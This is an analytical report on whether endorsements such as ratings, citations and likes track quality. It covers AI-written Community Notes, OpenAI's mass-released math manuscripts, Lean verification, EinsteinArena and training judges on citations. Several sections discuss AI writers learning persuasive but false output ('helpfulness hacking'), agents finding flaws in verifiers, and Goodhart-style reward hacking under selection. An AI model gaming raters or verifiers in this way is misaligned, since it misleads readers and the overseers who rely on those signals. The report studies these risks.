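For note A, the model has to satisfy 0.2 + iₙ − fₙ = 0.95 on the left and 0.2 + iₙ + fₙ = 0.15 on the right. Adding the two equations gives an intercept of 0.35, just below the threshold. Note B's viewpoint factor is zero because both sides like it equally, so all of its appeal goes into the intercept. Note A would easily win a simple vote because 80 of its raters are on the left and only 20 are on the right, but in this model the larger group cannot outvote the smaller one.

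The model also penalises large values, and does so five times as heavily for intercepts as for viewpoint factors. This matters most when only one side has rated a note. If nobody on the right had rated note A, any intercept and factor with iₙ − fₙ = 0.75 would fit the ratings. The combination with the smallest penalty has an intercept of only 0.125, a sixth of that 0.75. Support from one side therefore raises a note's score only slightly until someone on the other side agrees.

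People with the same politics tend to make the same mistakes, and the viewpoint term in bridging removes much of the effect of those mistakes. But it can't remove a mistake that both sides make. If raters on the left and right both accept a false note because it is calm, fluent and links to a respected newspaper, their approval raises the note's intercept.

Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter tested bridging in surveys of the site's users. People who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by a supermajority vote. In a later survey, the reduction with bridging was 26%. However, these surveys measured whether notes changed people's minds, which a persuasive false note would also have done.

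### The MIT field study

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post that users had flagged, one model searched the web and X for evidence. A second model declined to write a note for about 36% of posts and drafted notes for the rest. Li and Bakker then compared the AI notes with notes people had written on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

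| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of notes | 1,614 | 1,332 |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Average score | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Shown to readers | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Marked as not helpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |

On average, individual raters scored AI notes higher than human notes, whether they were left-leaning, right-leaning or near the political centre. On a scale from 0 to 1, the lead was about 0.10 among raters near the centre, similar among left-leaning raters, and only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. In Li and Bakker's main statistical model, the lead disappears at a viewpoint factor of about 0.55 and reverses for raters further to the right. The small lead among right-leaning raters is especially important because a bridging system depends on support from raters with differing viewpoints.

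X showed fewer of the AI notes partly because they arrived late. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, whereas people could write a note at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Late notes collect fewer ratings, and the penalty in the scoring model keeps a note's score close to zero until it has enough of them. This would also explain why fewer AI notes were marked as not helpful.

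To correct for timing, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. With these scores, 2.40% of AI notes and 1.89% of human notes would have passed the threshold, a difference that could be due to chance. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time, preferred the AI note 16% of the time and the human note 13%. The AI notes seem to have a real but small advantage.

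In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, Purnell (2026) of the R Street Institute, a think tank, found a much larger advantage for AI notes. Of all 423,915 notes from September 2025 to late March 2026, X had shown 18.0% of those written by AI and 8.9% of those written by humans. The two studies differ mainly in which human notes they counted. Purnell counted human notes on any post, while AI writers work only on posts that have already attracted attention. On the flagged posts in Li and Bakker's study, X showed 18% of human notes, the same share as Purnell's AI notes. Most of the apparent gap may therefore come from the choice of posts.

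### X's own AI writer

X's Community Notes team also runs an AI writer, the Community Writer, which has become by far the largest. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that, over four weeks in June 2026, it produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X showed, but used only 22% of the ratings. By September, X was showing 86% more notes a day than before it admitted AI writers.

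AI notes seem to add to human ones more than they replace them. Among posts with a visible note, 42% had no note proposed by a human and 30% had none proposed by an AI. Miller and colleagues infer that human contributors saw the AI notes, found them helpful and decided not to write their own. Some probably did, but the 42% figure would be the same if no human had intended to write a note on those posts.

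Eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to the news site Indicator. If one of these writers misjudges a certain kind of source, the same mistake could appear in thousands of notes, with only the raters to catch it. Keith Coleman, a vice-president of product at X, replied that the growing number of AI notes showed that people valued them. The people who rate notes do value them, but the notes could still be wrong.

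### Revising notes in response to raters

Since February 2026, contributors have also been able to ask for changes to some AI notes. X's model Grok drafts a "collaborative note", people rate it and suggest improvements, and Grok decides whether to revise it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied all 19,146 versions of these notes up to 5 May.

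About 40% of suggestions challenged a claim, 21% were about whether the post needed a note, and 16% asked for more context. Grok was most likely to adopt criticisms of sources (38%) and edits to the wording or format (31%). It adopted only 1% of suggestions that expressed a moral or personal opinion. Nearly half of all suggestions contained nothing verifiable.

The final version of a note scored higher on average than the first, which De and colleagues take as evidence that feedback improves notes. Some of the increase may be due to luck, however. Grok readily replaces low-scoring versions but seldom replaces high-scoring ones, so a version that scores well by chance is more likely to be the last.

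In the 285 revisions with enough data, raters seemed to reward edits to wording or format almost as much as challenges to claims. Adopting a challenge to a claim raised a note's score by about 0.085, and adopting an edit to the wording or format raised it by 0.081. Whether a suggestion could be verified made no clear difference. Better wording may well make a note more helpful without making it more accurate.

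Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached readers, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes in the same period. The collaborative notes had a median of five raters, and 41% of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second. Each revision therefore needs approval from a mostly new group of raters.

### Does "helpful" mean accurate?

Raters can give reasons for their ratings, and these suggest that they prefer the sources and tone of AI notes. In Li and Bakker's study, 58% of favourable ratings of AI notes praised the sources, compared with 51% for human notes. Among unfavourable ratings, 15% called an AI note argumentative or biased, compared with 22% for human notes. There was no clear difference in the share of unfavourable ratings that called the note incorrect, which was 24.0% for AI notes and 22.6% for human notes. Purnell's figures were 31.9% and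 31.6%. AI notes received slightly fewer unfavourable ratings, so about 10% of all ratings of AI notes called them incorrect, compared with 11% for human notes.

The most common complaint specific to AI notes was that they were unnecessary. Li and Bakker's AI writer sometimes corrected jokes and opinions as if they were factual claims.

A rater's tag is only an opinion, so measuring accuracy requires checking the notes themselves. There appears to be no expert audit of the AI-written notes that X has shown. The available evidence concerns notes written by people, notes that X never showed, or individual mistakes.

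The most favourable evidence is a 2024 audit, cited by Miller and colleagues, which found that 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes it examined were entirely accurate. But people wrote those notes, and good sources on vaccines are easy to find.

*Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a less reassuring result for human-written health notes. AI judges checked 634 notes that the crowd had rated as helpful, assessing in turn whether the evidence was relevant, whether the note represented its sources faithfully, and whether it was helpful. Only 73% passed all three checks. Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. But some of the other 27% may have been accurate, since a true note could fail for being unhelpful and the AI judges may have made mistakes.

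*GitSearch* (2026) asked human evaluators whether AI-written notes were factually correct and supported by their sources. But it tested a new method offline, so those notes never went through X's rating process.

CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI note that falsely claimed a video of an October 2025 protest in Boston was from 2017. Another AI writer seemed to lack the information that Donald Trump was serving a second term. X showed neither writer's note to ordinary readers, although the Boston note spread anyway because contributors could see the draft and someone posted a screenshot. These cases suggest that raters catch some errors, but anyone who follows the news could recognise these mistakes, so they are weak evidence about whether raters catch subtler ones.

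X often fails to show accurate notes, too. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) cites an analysis of the 2024 US presidential election in which 74% of accurate notes never appeared. The likelihood ratio for a visible note is the share of accurate notes that X shows divided by the share of inaccurate notes that it shows. Nobody has measured the second share for AI writers. If X showed the other 26% of accurate notes, the ratio would be about 5 if it also showed 5% of inaccurate ones, and 26 if it showed 1%. A reader would have good reason to trust a visible note in either case, but much more in the second.

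One reason accurate notes fail is that bridging gives each side something close to a veto. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a false rumour that one update of the vote count contained no ballots for the candidate Pratt. The county's public records refuted it, as did a federal prosecutor from Pratt's side of politics, yet Community Notes had trouble correcting it. Organised groups can exploit the veto. CJR also reported on a Telegram channel that asked its 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note about one of its claims. The note had been rated helpful within three hours but lost that status about a day later. The downvotes may not have caused the change, but the subscribers who responded were hardly judging the note independently.

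### The raters' time

A note needs about ten ratings before X will show it, and AI writers can produce notes much faster than volunteers can rate them. In Purnell's data, 72% of AI notes and 80% of human notes were still undecided. More raters would help only some undecided notes. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of them had fewer than ten ratings, so the other 46% had enough ratings but the raters didn't agree.

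X's writer uses raters' time sparingly. One model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a visible note, and others discard drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. Once a note goes to raters, another model checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if it seems unlikely to become visible. Partly as a result, all other writers combined used nearly four times as many ratings per visible note as X's writer.

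The saving may have a drawback, because the model can delete a note after only three or four ratings if its confidence is high enough. A few early raters can then decide the outcome for everyone, and someone with better knowledge who arrives an hour later can no longer rate the note. Early choices also had lasting effects in the Music Lab and in the communities of agents that picked economics papers, but there the less popular items remained on the list.

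### Writers that learn to please

X designed each part of the Community Writer to win raters' approval. It trained one version of Grok on what raters had found helpful and another to predict whether a draft would pass. X also sets each AI writer's daily limit by its success rate, which is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, divided by all of its recent notes that count. A writer with a rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500.

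In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) recommended letting AI write notes, having humans rate them, and training the AI writers on those ratings. They also warned that the writers might learn to produce persuasive but false notes, which they called "helpfulness hacking", or might settle on one bland, inoffensive style. Three of them later co-wrote the account of X's AI note writer.

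X has one check that does not depend only on raters' preferences. For posts with pictures or video, a model compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the sources and rejects the note if they don't match. Raters' preferences also offer some protection. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025) found that the odds of a helpful vote are 2.7 times as high for notes that link to an outside source, so notes written to win approval will tend to cite sources. But raters who don't open the link won't know whether the source supports the claim.

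There is no direct evidence that training on ratings has made notes less accurate. The similar rates of "incorrect" tags are only weak evidence that it hasn't, because raters would not tag the notes of an AI writer that had learned to make errors they miss. Experts could look for such errors by checking a random sample of visible notes without knowing who wrote them, and repeating the check whenever X retrains its AI writer.

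### What could work for research papers

Community Notes suit crowd rating because they are quick to check. The AI notes in Li and Bakker's study averaged 36 words and one or two links. A research paper may take an expert hours to check. Even among notes, raters seem to avoid hard cases. Wack and colleagues collected about 2,250 vaccine-related posts and had 382 survey participants judge how difficult their claims would be to check. The more difficult a claim seemed, the less likely it was to receive a visible note, which they attribute to raters skipping claims that need effort. If they are right, a voluntary crowd would mostly rate papers with obvious faults and skip the plausible ones.

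Notes can also rely on other people's checking. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) found that helpful notes rely on professional fact-checks more than unhelpful ones do. For a new research result, there is usually no earlier check to cite.

Bridging could be useful in a field with rival schools of thought, where approval from both would mean more than approval from one. But the model needs many ratings to estimate who usually disagrees with whom. The original version excluded notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten. The volunteers who reviewed the FARS papers wrote about five reviews each, and no paper had more than three reviewers, so that version would have excluded every paper.

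The label "needs more ratings" would be easier to adopt. It shows contributors that the crowd has not yet decided, which a count of zero citations does not. Submission limits based on an author's past results could also be fairer than arXiv's cap of two submissions a month for everyone. These limits would have to use a more reliable measure than approval, such as whether the author's earlier results matched their artifacts. Otherwise, they would reward agents for pleasing reviewers.

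Perhaps the best use of the system would be to rate specific criticisms instead of whole papers. An AI reviewer could point out in a note that a number in a paper differs from the one in its log file, and link to the relevant line. A volunteer could confirm that in a minute or two, and people from rival schools of thought would have little reason to disagree about it. This would not work for a badly designed experiment whose numbers all match, because raters would have to understand the experiment to judge the note.

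## Mathematical results checked by program and by experts

Anyone who finds an error in a mathematical proof can point to the faulty step, and others can confirm the error, so mathematicians don't need to count opinions to find out whether a proof is correct. A program called a verifier can also check some results. But people often endorse results before anyone has checked them.

### Ten Erdős problems

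Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists many of them and marks the open ones. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten of these problems and made progress on eleven more.

Bloom explained within days that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers with solutions to the problems. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, Weil deleted his post and OpenAI researchers deleted or revised theirs. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, thought it showed how useful AI could be for searching the literature.

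The first people to endorse the claim worked for the company that made the model and seem to have relied on the same label on the same website. Their posts therefore provided little more evidence than one person's judgment, however many people shared them. One person who knew what the label meant objected, and that was enough to correct them.

A proof checker would not have caught this mistake, because the mistake was about whether the published solutions were new. If they were correct, the checker would have accepted formal versions of them.

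In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. This time Bloom co-signed a paper verifying the result, according to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026). His endorsement was stronger evidence because he had publicly rejected the earlier claim, whereas an endorsement from someone who endorses every claim doesn't change the odds that a result is correct.

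### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%.

OpenAI's announcement had 15.2 million views and 33,300 likes by the next day, according to a screenshot in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026). Each like applied to all 722 manuscripts at once, so the likes could not help a reader tell a sound manuscript from an unsound one. Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, complained that much of social media had started cheering without knowing what it was cheering for.

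In *OpenAI drops a bomb on maths*, the economist Gans (2026) called the day OpenAI released its mathematical results probably the biggest day of scientific advancement in history. He acknowledged that the work was hard to evaluate and that he was relying on the discussion he had seen. Relying on this kind of social proof was reasonable for someone outside mathematics, but the discussion was good evidence only to the extent that its participants had read the papers.

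OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). The sign error was about as serious whether an outside reader or someone at OpenAI noticed it, and the announcement's likes did not offset it.

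These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that is not an estimate of the error rate, because nobody could have read most of the release in a few days. Errors in the manuscripts are also not independent. For example, one paper settles Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release, so a serious error in either would also invalidate the proof.

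Readers had to choose where to start. Leech and colleagues sorted results by significance, originality and whether they came with a formal proof. They judged significance partly by an AI-made list of the 500 most important open problems, 90 of which the release addressed. Olle Häggström, a probability theorist, pointed to five papers on percolation, the study of how connected paths form in random networks. He recalled in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* (Häggström, 2026) that he had tried and failed to solve these problems himself.

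Someone who has failed to solve a problem often knows where a proof is likely to go wrong, so Häggström's way of choosing is probably better for finding errors. But both methods favour well-known problems. A paper on an obscure problem may attract no objections because nobody has read it.

### Approving a proof or looking for errors

The way a crowd combines its judgments can matter more than its members' skill. Suppose 20 mathematicians read a proof with a serious error, and each has an independent 10% chance of noticing it. If those who notice nothing approve the proof and the majority decides, at least 11 readers must notice the error for the crowd to reject the proof. The chance of that is less than one in a million. If one valid objection is enough to reject the proof, only one reader must notice the error, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

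A sound proof contains no serious errors, so one confirmed serious error outweighs any number of approvals. Its likelihood ratio is zero, which reduces the odds that the proof as written is sound to zero. The theorem may still be true, and the author may be able to repair the proof, as OpenAI did for some of its manuscripts.

But others must be able to confirm the objection. If each of the 20 readers had a 5% chance of raising a false objection to a sound proof, and every objection counted, the crowd would reject 64% of sound proofs. A dispute over a sign is usually easy to settle because anyone with the right training can redo the calculation. Whether an experiment used enough datasets is harder to settle. The papers under review clearly refuted 18% of the concrete criticisms that Liu, Guo and colleagues examined in conference reviews.

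A lack of objections is evidence that a manuscript is correct only if people have read it carefully. If 5% of manuscripts contain a serious error and a careful reader finds such an error half the time, the chance of an error falls to 2.6% after one careful reading without an objection, and to 0.7% after three independent readings without one. If nobody has read the manuscript, the chance is still 5%. A page that listed only objections would look the same in all three cases, so it would help to display the number of careful readings as well.

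### What a proof checker guarantees

After attempting ten research-level problems with AI, OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) that the correctness of the proofs was hard to establish without expert review.

A proof checker removes much of this work. The author translates the theorem and its proof into a formal language, and the program checks every step against the basic rules of logic. The most popular proof checker among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013. If a step does not follow, Lean rejects the proof, however convincing the prose version is.

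Until recently, translating proofs into a form that a program can check was too slow for most papers. Thomas Hales estimates in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. Anthropic's AI formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean.

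About 45% of OpenAI's 722 papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. The three withdrawn papers had none. This is only weak evidence for Lean's value, because one error caused all three withdrawals, and an error placed at random would have had a 55% chance of being in a paper without code. A better reason to trust Lean is that a sign error that breaks an argument would also prevent the formal proof from passing.

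Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that can make a checker accept a false proof. Someone also has to run the check. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He said he could not vouch for the proof until he had seen the code compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

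### Does the formal statement match the theorem?

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to check that the statement means what the paper says. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include zero. The statement is therefore false, because both sides are equal when a, b and c are all zero. Lean would still accept it as well-formed, but no proof of it would pass the checker.

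A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the author required a, b and c to be positive but also required c to be smaller than a. The left side would then always be larger than the right, and Lean would accept a proof of a few lines for a correct result that is not Fermat's Last Theorem.

Such mistakes are easier to rule out for some theorems than for others. One of OpenAI's papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues see little room for trickery in the theorem's formal statement, because it is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function in mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check.

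The AI company Axiom produced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the groups from which mathematicians can build every other finite group. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions specify what the list contains. According to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the list's 26 exceptional groups.

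He considers the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the list would usually be missing a real one, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But a proof would not rule out a definition loose enough to cover groups that don't belong on the list.

For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who took the presence of Lean code as an endorsement of the main result would have been misled.

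According to the Xena post, nobody had systematically run these checks on the release by mid-November, though the post's author had no reason to expect failures. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. This could happen, for example, if thousands of later proofs relied on definitions nobody had read.

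### Credit and importance

Checking a formal proof by program does not establish who deserves credit for the result, because the proof is equally valid whether its main idea is new or comes from an uncited paper. In the Erdős case, someone who knew the literature had to correct the record.

Before the October release, critics had accused OpenAI of misconduct over its earlier results, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio said the company should meet the same academic standards as everyone else. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians.

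Experts can also agree that a result is correct but disagree about its value. The Association for Human Mathematics, an independent group of professional mathematicians, condemned the October release partly because "mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects that objection in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). He knows of no direct practical uses for the results, but expects that mathematicians who understand the new ideas could do all sorts of things with them. The value of a result therefore depends partly on whether people take the time to understand it, which isn't necessary for a proof checker to verify it.

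### EinsteinArena

Moltbook ranks agents' posts by votes. EinsteinArena, which launched in March 2026, also gives agents a forum, but a program ranks their work. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) explains that each problem has a public verifier that scores every submission and a leaderboard that shows each agent's best solution. To take first place, an agent must beat the current best score by a minimum amount, so that rounding errors can't decide the ranking.

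Agents use the forum to share partial results and failed attempts, but agreement there does not change a solution's score. Submitting a bad solution from many accounts does not raise its score either. An unknown agent can rank first immediately if its solution is better than the others.

By May 2026, agents had set records on 11 of the 15 problems. The best-known case is the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In two dimensions it is six, which can be checked with coins. In 11 dimensions, the largest known arrangement had 582 spheres for about 40 years. People then raised the record to 592, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system raised it to 593.

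Agents on EinsteinArena reached 594 by building on each other's work. One group of agents, alpha_omega_agents, submitted an arrangement in which the spheres overlapped slightly. Another agent, KawaiiCorgi, started from this arrangement, found a better way to measure the overlap, and reduced the overlap from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. The solution was still not valid, but the agent noticed that the numbers describing the spheres' relative positions were almost whole numbers, and rounding them removed the overlap.

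The researchers then had agents extend the method to 604 spheres. The arrangement was difficult to find but is simple to check. If every sphere has a radius of one, the centres of any two outer spheres must be at least two units apart, which means checking 182,106 pairs.

A record can be certain without being important, as some of the other results show:

| Problem | Previous best | EinsteinArena's best | Improvement |
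|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 593 | 604 | 1.9% |
| Flat polynomials (lower is better) | 1.34093 | 1.28093 | 4.5% |
| 21 circles in a rectangle | 2.365832133 | 2.365832255 | 0.000005% |
| A problem related to the prime number theorem | 0.92129 | 0.99490 | 8.0% |

The largest improvement in the table, on the prime number problem, may not be a record. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues describe the agents' results as better than any previous human or AI solution, but the previous best they list for this problem is AlphaEvolve's, and elsewhere they mention that people already had substantially better solutions. The verifier can confirm the score of 0.99490, but someone has to search the literature to find out whether it is new.

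The verifiers can also be wrong. Agents can download their code and test solutions on their own computers, so they can find flaws in the verifiers as well as better solutions. The researchers check the verifiers by hand and update them when agents expose flaws. They chose these problems because a program could score them quickly and objectively, but most research questions have no comparable verifier.

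## Supervising automated research through approval

Anyone who runs many research agents has to decide which of their papers to believe, and which behaviour to reward when training the next version. The case for using endorsement signals for both purposes has four premises:

1. People cannot check everything that agents produce.
2. Endorsements are cheap to collect.
3. Endorsed work is better, on average, than work without endorsements.
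4. This stays true when people select or train agents for the endorsements they receive.

People can't check everything. Dozens of volunteers took about as long to review most of the FARS papers as the system had taken to write them, and most research has no verifier.

Checking an endorsement count takes little time, but the count is informative only if someone has read the paper. A model trained to predict people's approval could make this reading unnecessary, at least once it has enough past approvals to learn from.

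The difference in quality between endorsed work and other work depends on the type of endorsement. A conference committee's acceptance of a paper is useful evidence that a second committee would accept it, while citation counts are almost no help in predicting whether a finding will replicate. But this evidence comes mostly from papers by people, who cared about approval but could not generate a thousand variants and keep the one reviewers liked best. It is little help in predicting whether endorsement would still be linked to quality if someone did that.

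### A judge trained on citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback, an attempt to turn endorsement into a training signal. Developers usually train chatbots on the preferences of paid raters, who compare pairs of answers. This method uses citations in place of the raters' preferences.

A model trained on raw citation counts would mostly learn that old papers in large fields have more citations. The researchers therefore paired arXiv papers from the same subcategory and about the same date, and labelled the more cited paper as better. They kept a pair only if the gap was at least eight citations and at least 30% of the higher count. A pair with 100 and 80 citations would be excluded, for example, because the gap is only 20% of the higher count. They obtained 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers, and 83%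 of the pairs were in physics.

The model, called Scientific Judge, reads both titles, abstracts and dates, reasons in writing and picks a paper. It answers each question several times. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The training program then rescales the rewards for each question by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. For example, if two of eight answers are correct, each correct one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program makes the reasoning behind positive scores more likely and the reasoning behind negative scores less likely, and it penalizes the model for moving too far from the original.

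The table gives results for the larger of two recent models that the researchers trained. An answer counts as correct only if the model picks the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Which paper has more... | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations (papers up to 2024) | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations (papers from 2025) | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
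| Favourable reviews at ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

A version trained only on computer science also improved in mathematics and physics. GPT-5.4, a much more general model without this training, scored 81.6% on the first test, 1.1 points below the trained model, and that gap could be due to chance. These pairs were also fairly easy, because one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other.

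Tong and colleagues conclude that AI can learn scientific taste, which they define as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact. They define impact as the total number of citations a paper can expect, so a model that predicts citations has the judging half of taste by definition. They also cite the philosopher David Hume, who thought that competent critics could establish a standard of taste by agreeing with each other. But nobody has to be a competent critic to cite a paper, and citations from the formulaic health papers that copied their references from a template would count as much as any others.

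Still, the judge has learned more than which authors are famous, since its accuracy also rose by 8 to 12 points on pairs linked to the same computer scientist and on pairs about closely matched topics. The result on ICLR reviews is the best evidence that the judge detects something about quality, because reviewers are supposed to read the whole paper. But the judge was almost as accurate at predicting online attention, and a timely idea with an attractive abstract would help a paper on all of these measures.

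The main limitation of using the judge to supervise agents is that it is given only the title and abstract. If an agent invents a result, the abstract may look the same as if the result were real. Even a judge that predicted citations perfectly would do little to identify which results replicate, because citations are a poor guide to replication. The judge could help someone decide what to read first.

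A laboratory could instead train a judge on the preferences of researchers it trusts. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) tests methods for doing this with 15 comparisons per researcher, but it covers only seven researchers, with ten test pairs each. A trusted researcher who reads only proposals can't spot a fabricated result either.

### Training a model to win the judge's approval

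Tong and colleagues then used a small version of the judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper's title and abstract and proposes a follow-up study. The model writes several proposals for each paper, the judge compares every pair, and each proposal's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

After training, the larger Scientific Thinker's proposals won 81.5% of comparisons with those the same model wrote before training, and 83.0% on papers published after the training period. Its average win rate against three stronger models rose from 30.3% to 54.2%.

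But the referees in these contests were also language models, which voted for the proposal they judged to have the higher potential impact. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the proposed studies. The contests therefore show that training for one model's approval also increased approval from other models, which may simply have similar preferences.

A comparison in the same paper supports this suspicion. When the researchers replaced the judge with the same model before it was trained on citations, Scientific Thinker still won 73.0% of its contests, so about three quarters of the improvement over an even split did not require citations. A better test would be to carry out a random sample of proposals from before and after training and have experts compare the results without knowing which were which.

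### The most endorsed of 1,000 papers

Selection is simpler than training and easier to analyse. Suppose an organisation has agents write 1,000 papers and acts on the one with the most endorsements. Measure quality and endorsement in standard deviations from their averages, and suppose that they are jointly normal (roughly, both follow bell curves and are related by a straight line plus random scatter) with a correlation of 0.3. This is about the correlation between stars and engineering scores among agent repositories. Then

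quality = 0.3 × endorsement + 0.954 × everything endorsers miss

where the last term is an independent bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

How far above average is the most endorsed paper? According to *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, the highest of n draws from a bell curve averages about

(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

standard deviations above the mean. For 1,000 papers this is 3.24. The most endorsed paper therefore has an average quality of 0.3 × 3.24, or 0.97, while the best paper in the batch averages 3.24. Picking by endorsement is clearly better than picking at random, which would give an average of zero. But a paper at 0.97 would rank only about 166th out of 1,000, and there is a 16% chance that the most endorsed paper is below average.

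Writing more papers helps very slowly. With a million papers, the most endorsed one would average 1.46. If the organisation kept the original 1,000 papers and raised the correlation to 0.5, the most endorsed one would average 1.62.

So far, selecting harder always helps, even if only a little. But it may not, according to Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." Suppose endorsement is the sum of quality and persuasiveness, where persuasiveness is anything else that wins approval. Whether selecting harder helps then depends on how common extremely persuasive papers are.

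If persuasiveness follows a bell curve, extremely persuasive papers are very rare. A paper six standard deviations above average is more than a million times as rare as one three standard deviations above. With a heavy-tailed distribution, such extremes are much more common. In the example below, a paper twice as persuasive is only eight times as rare. The correlation between endorsement and quality is 0.3 in both cases.

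| Papers written | Quality of the best paper | Quality of the most endorsed, bell curve | Quality of the most endorsed, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 1.46 | 0.01 |

With ten papers, the organisation could hardly tell the two cases apart. With 1,000, selection loses almost all of its benefit in the heavy-tailed case, because the winner is nearly always an extraordinarily persuasive paper of ordinary quality. A pilot study that measured a correlation of 0.3 would not have revealed the problem.

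Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results. Let V be quality and X an independent error such as persuasiveness, and keep only papers where V + X is at least t. If the tail of X is sufficiently heavier than that of V, then as t rises,

average of V among the papers kept → average of V among all papers

If X has a lighter tail than any exponential distribution and V has no upper limit, the average quality of the papers kept instead grows without limit.

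To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, which is encouraging. Citation and upvote counts are less reassuring. On Moltbook, for example, most posts had no upvotes and the top post had thousands. Unless quality is just as uneven, much of the difference in upvotes must come from something else, and the error would then have a heavy tail.

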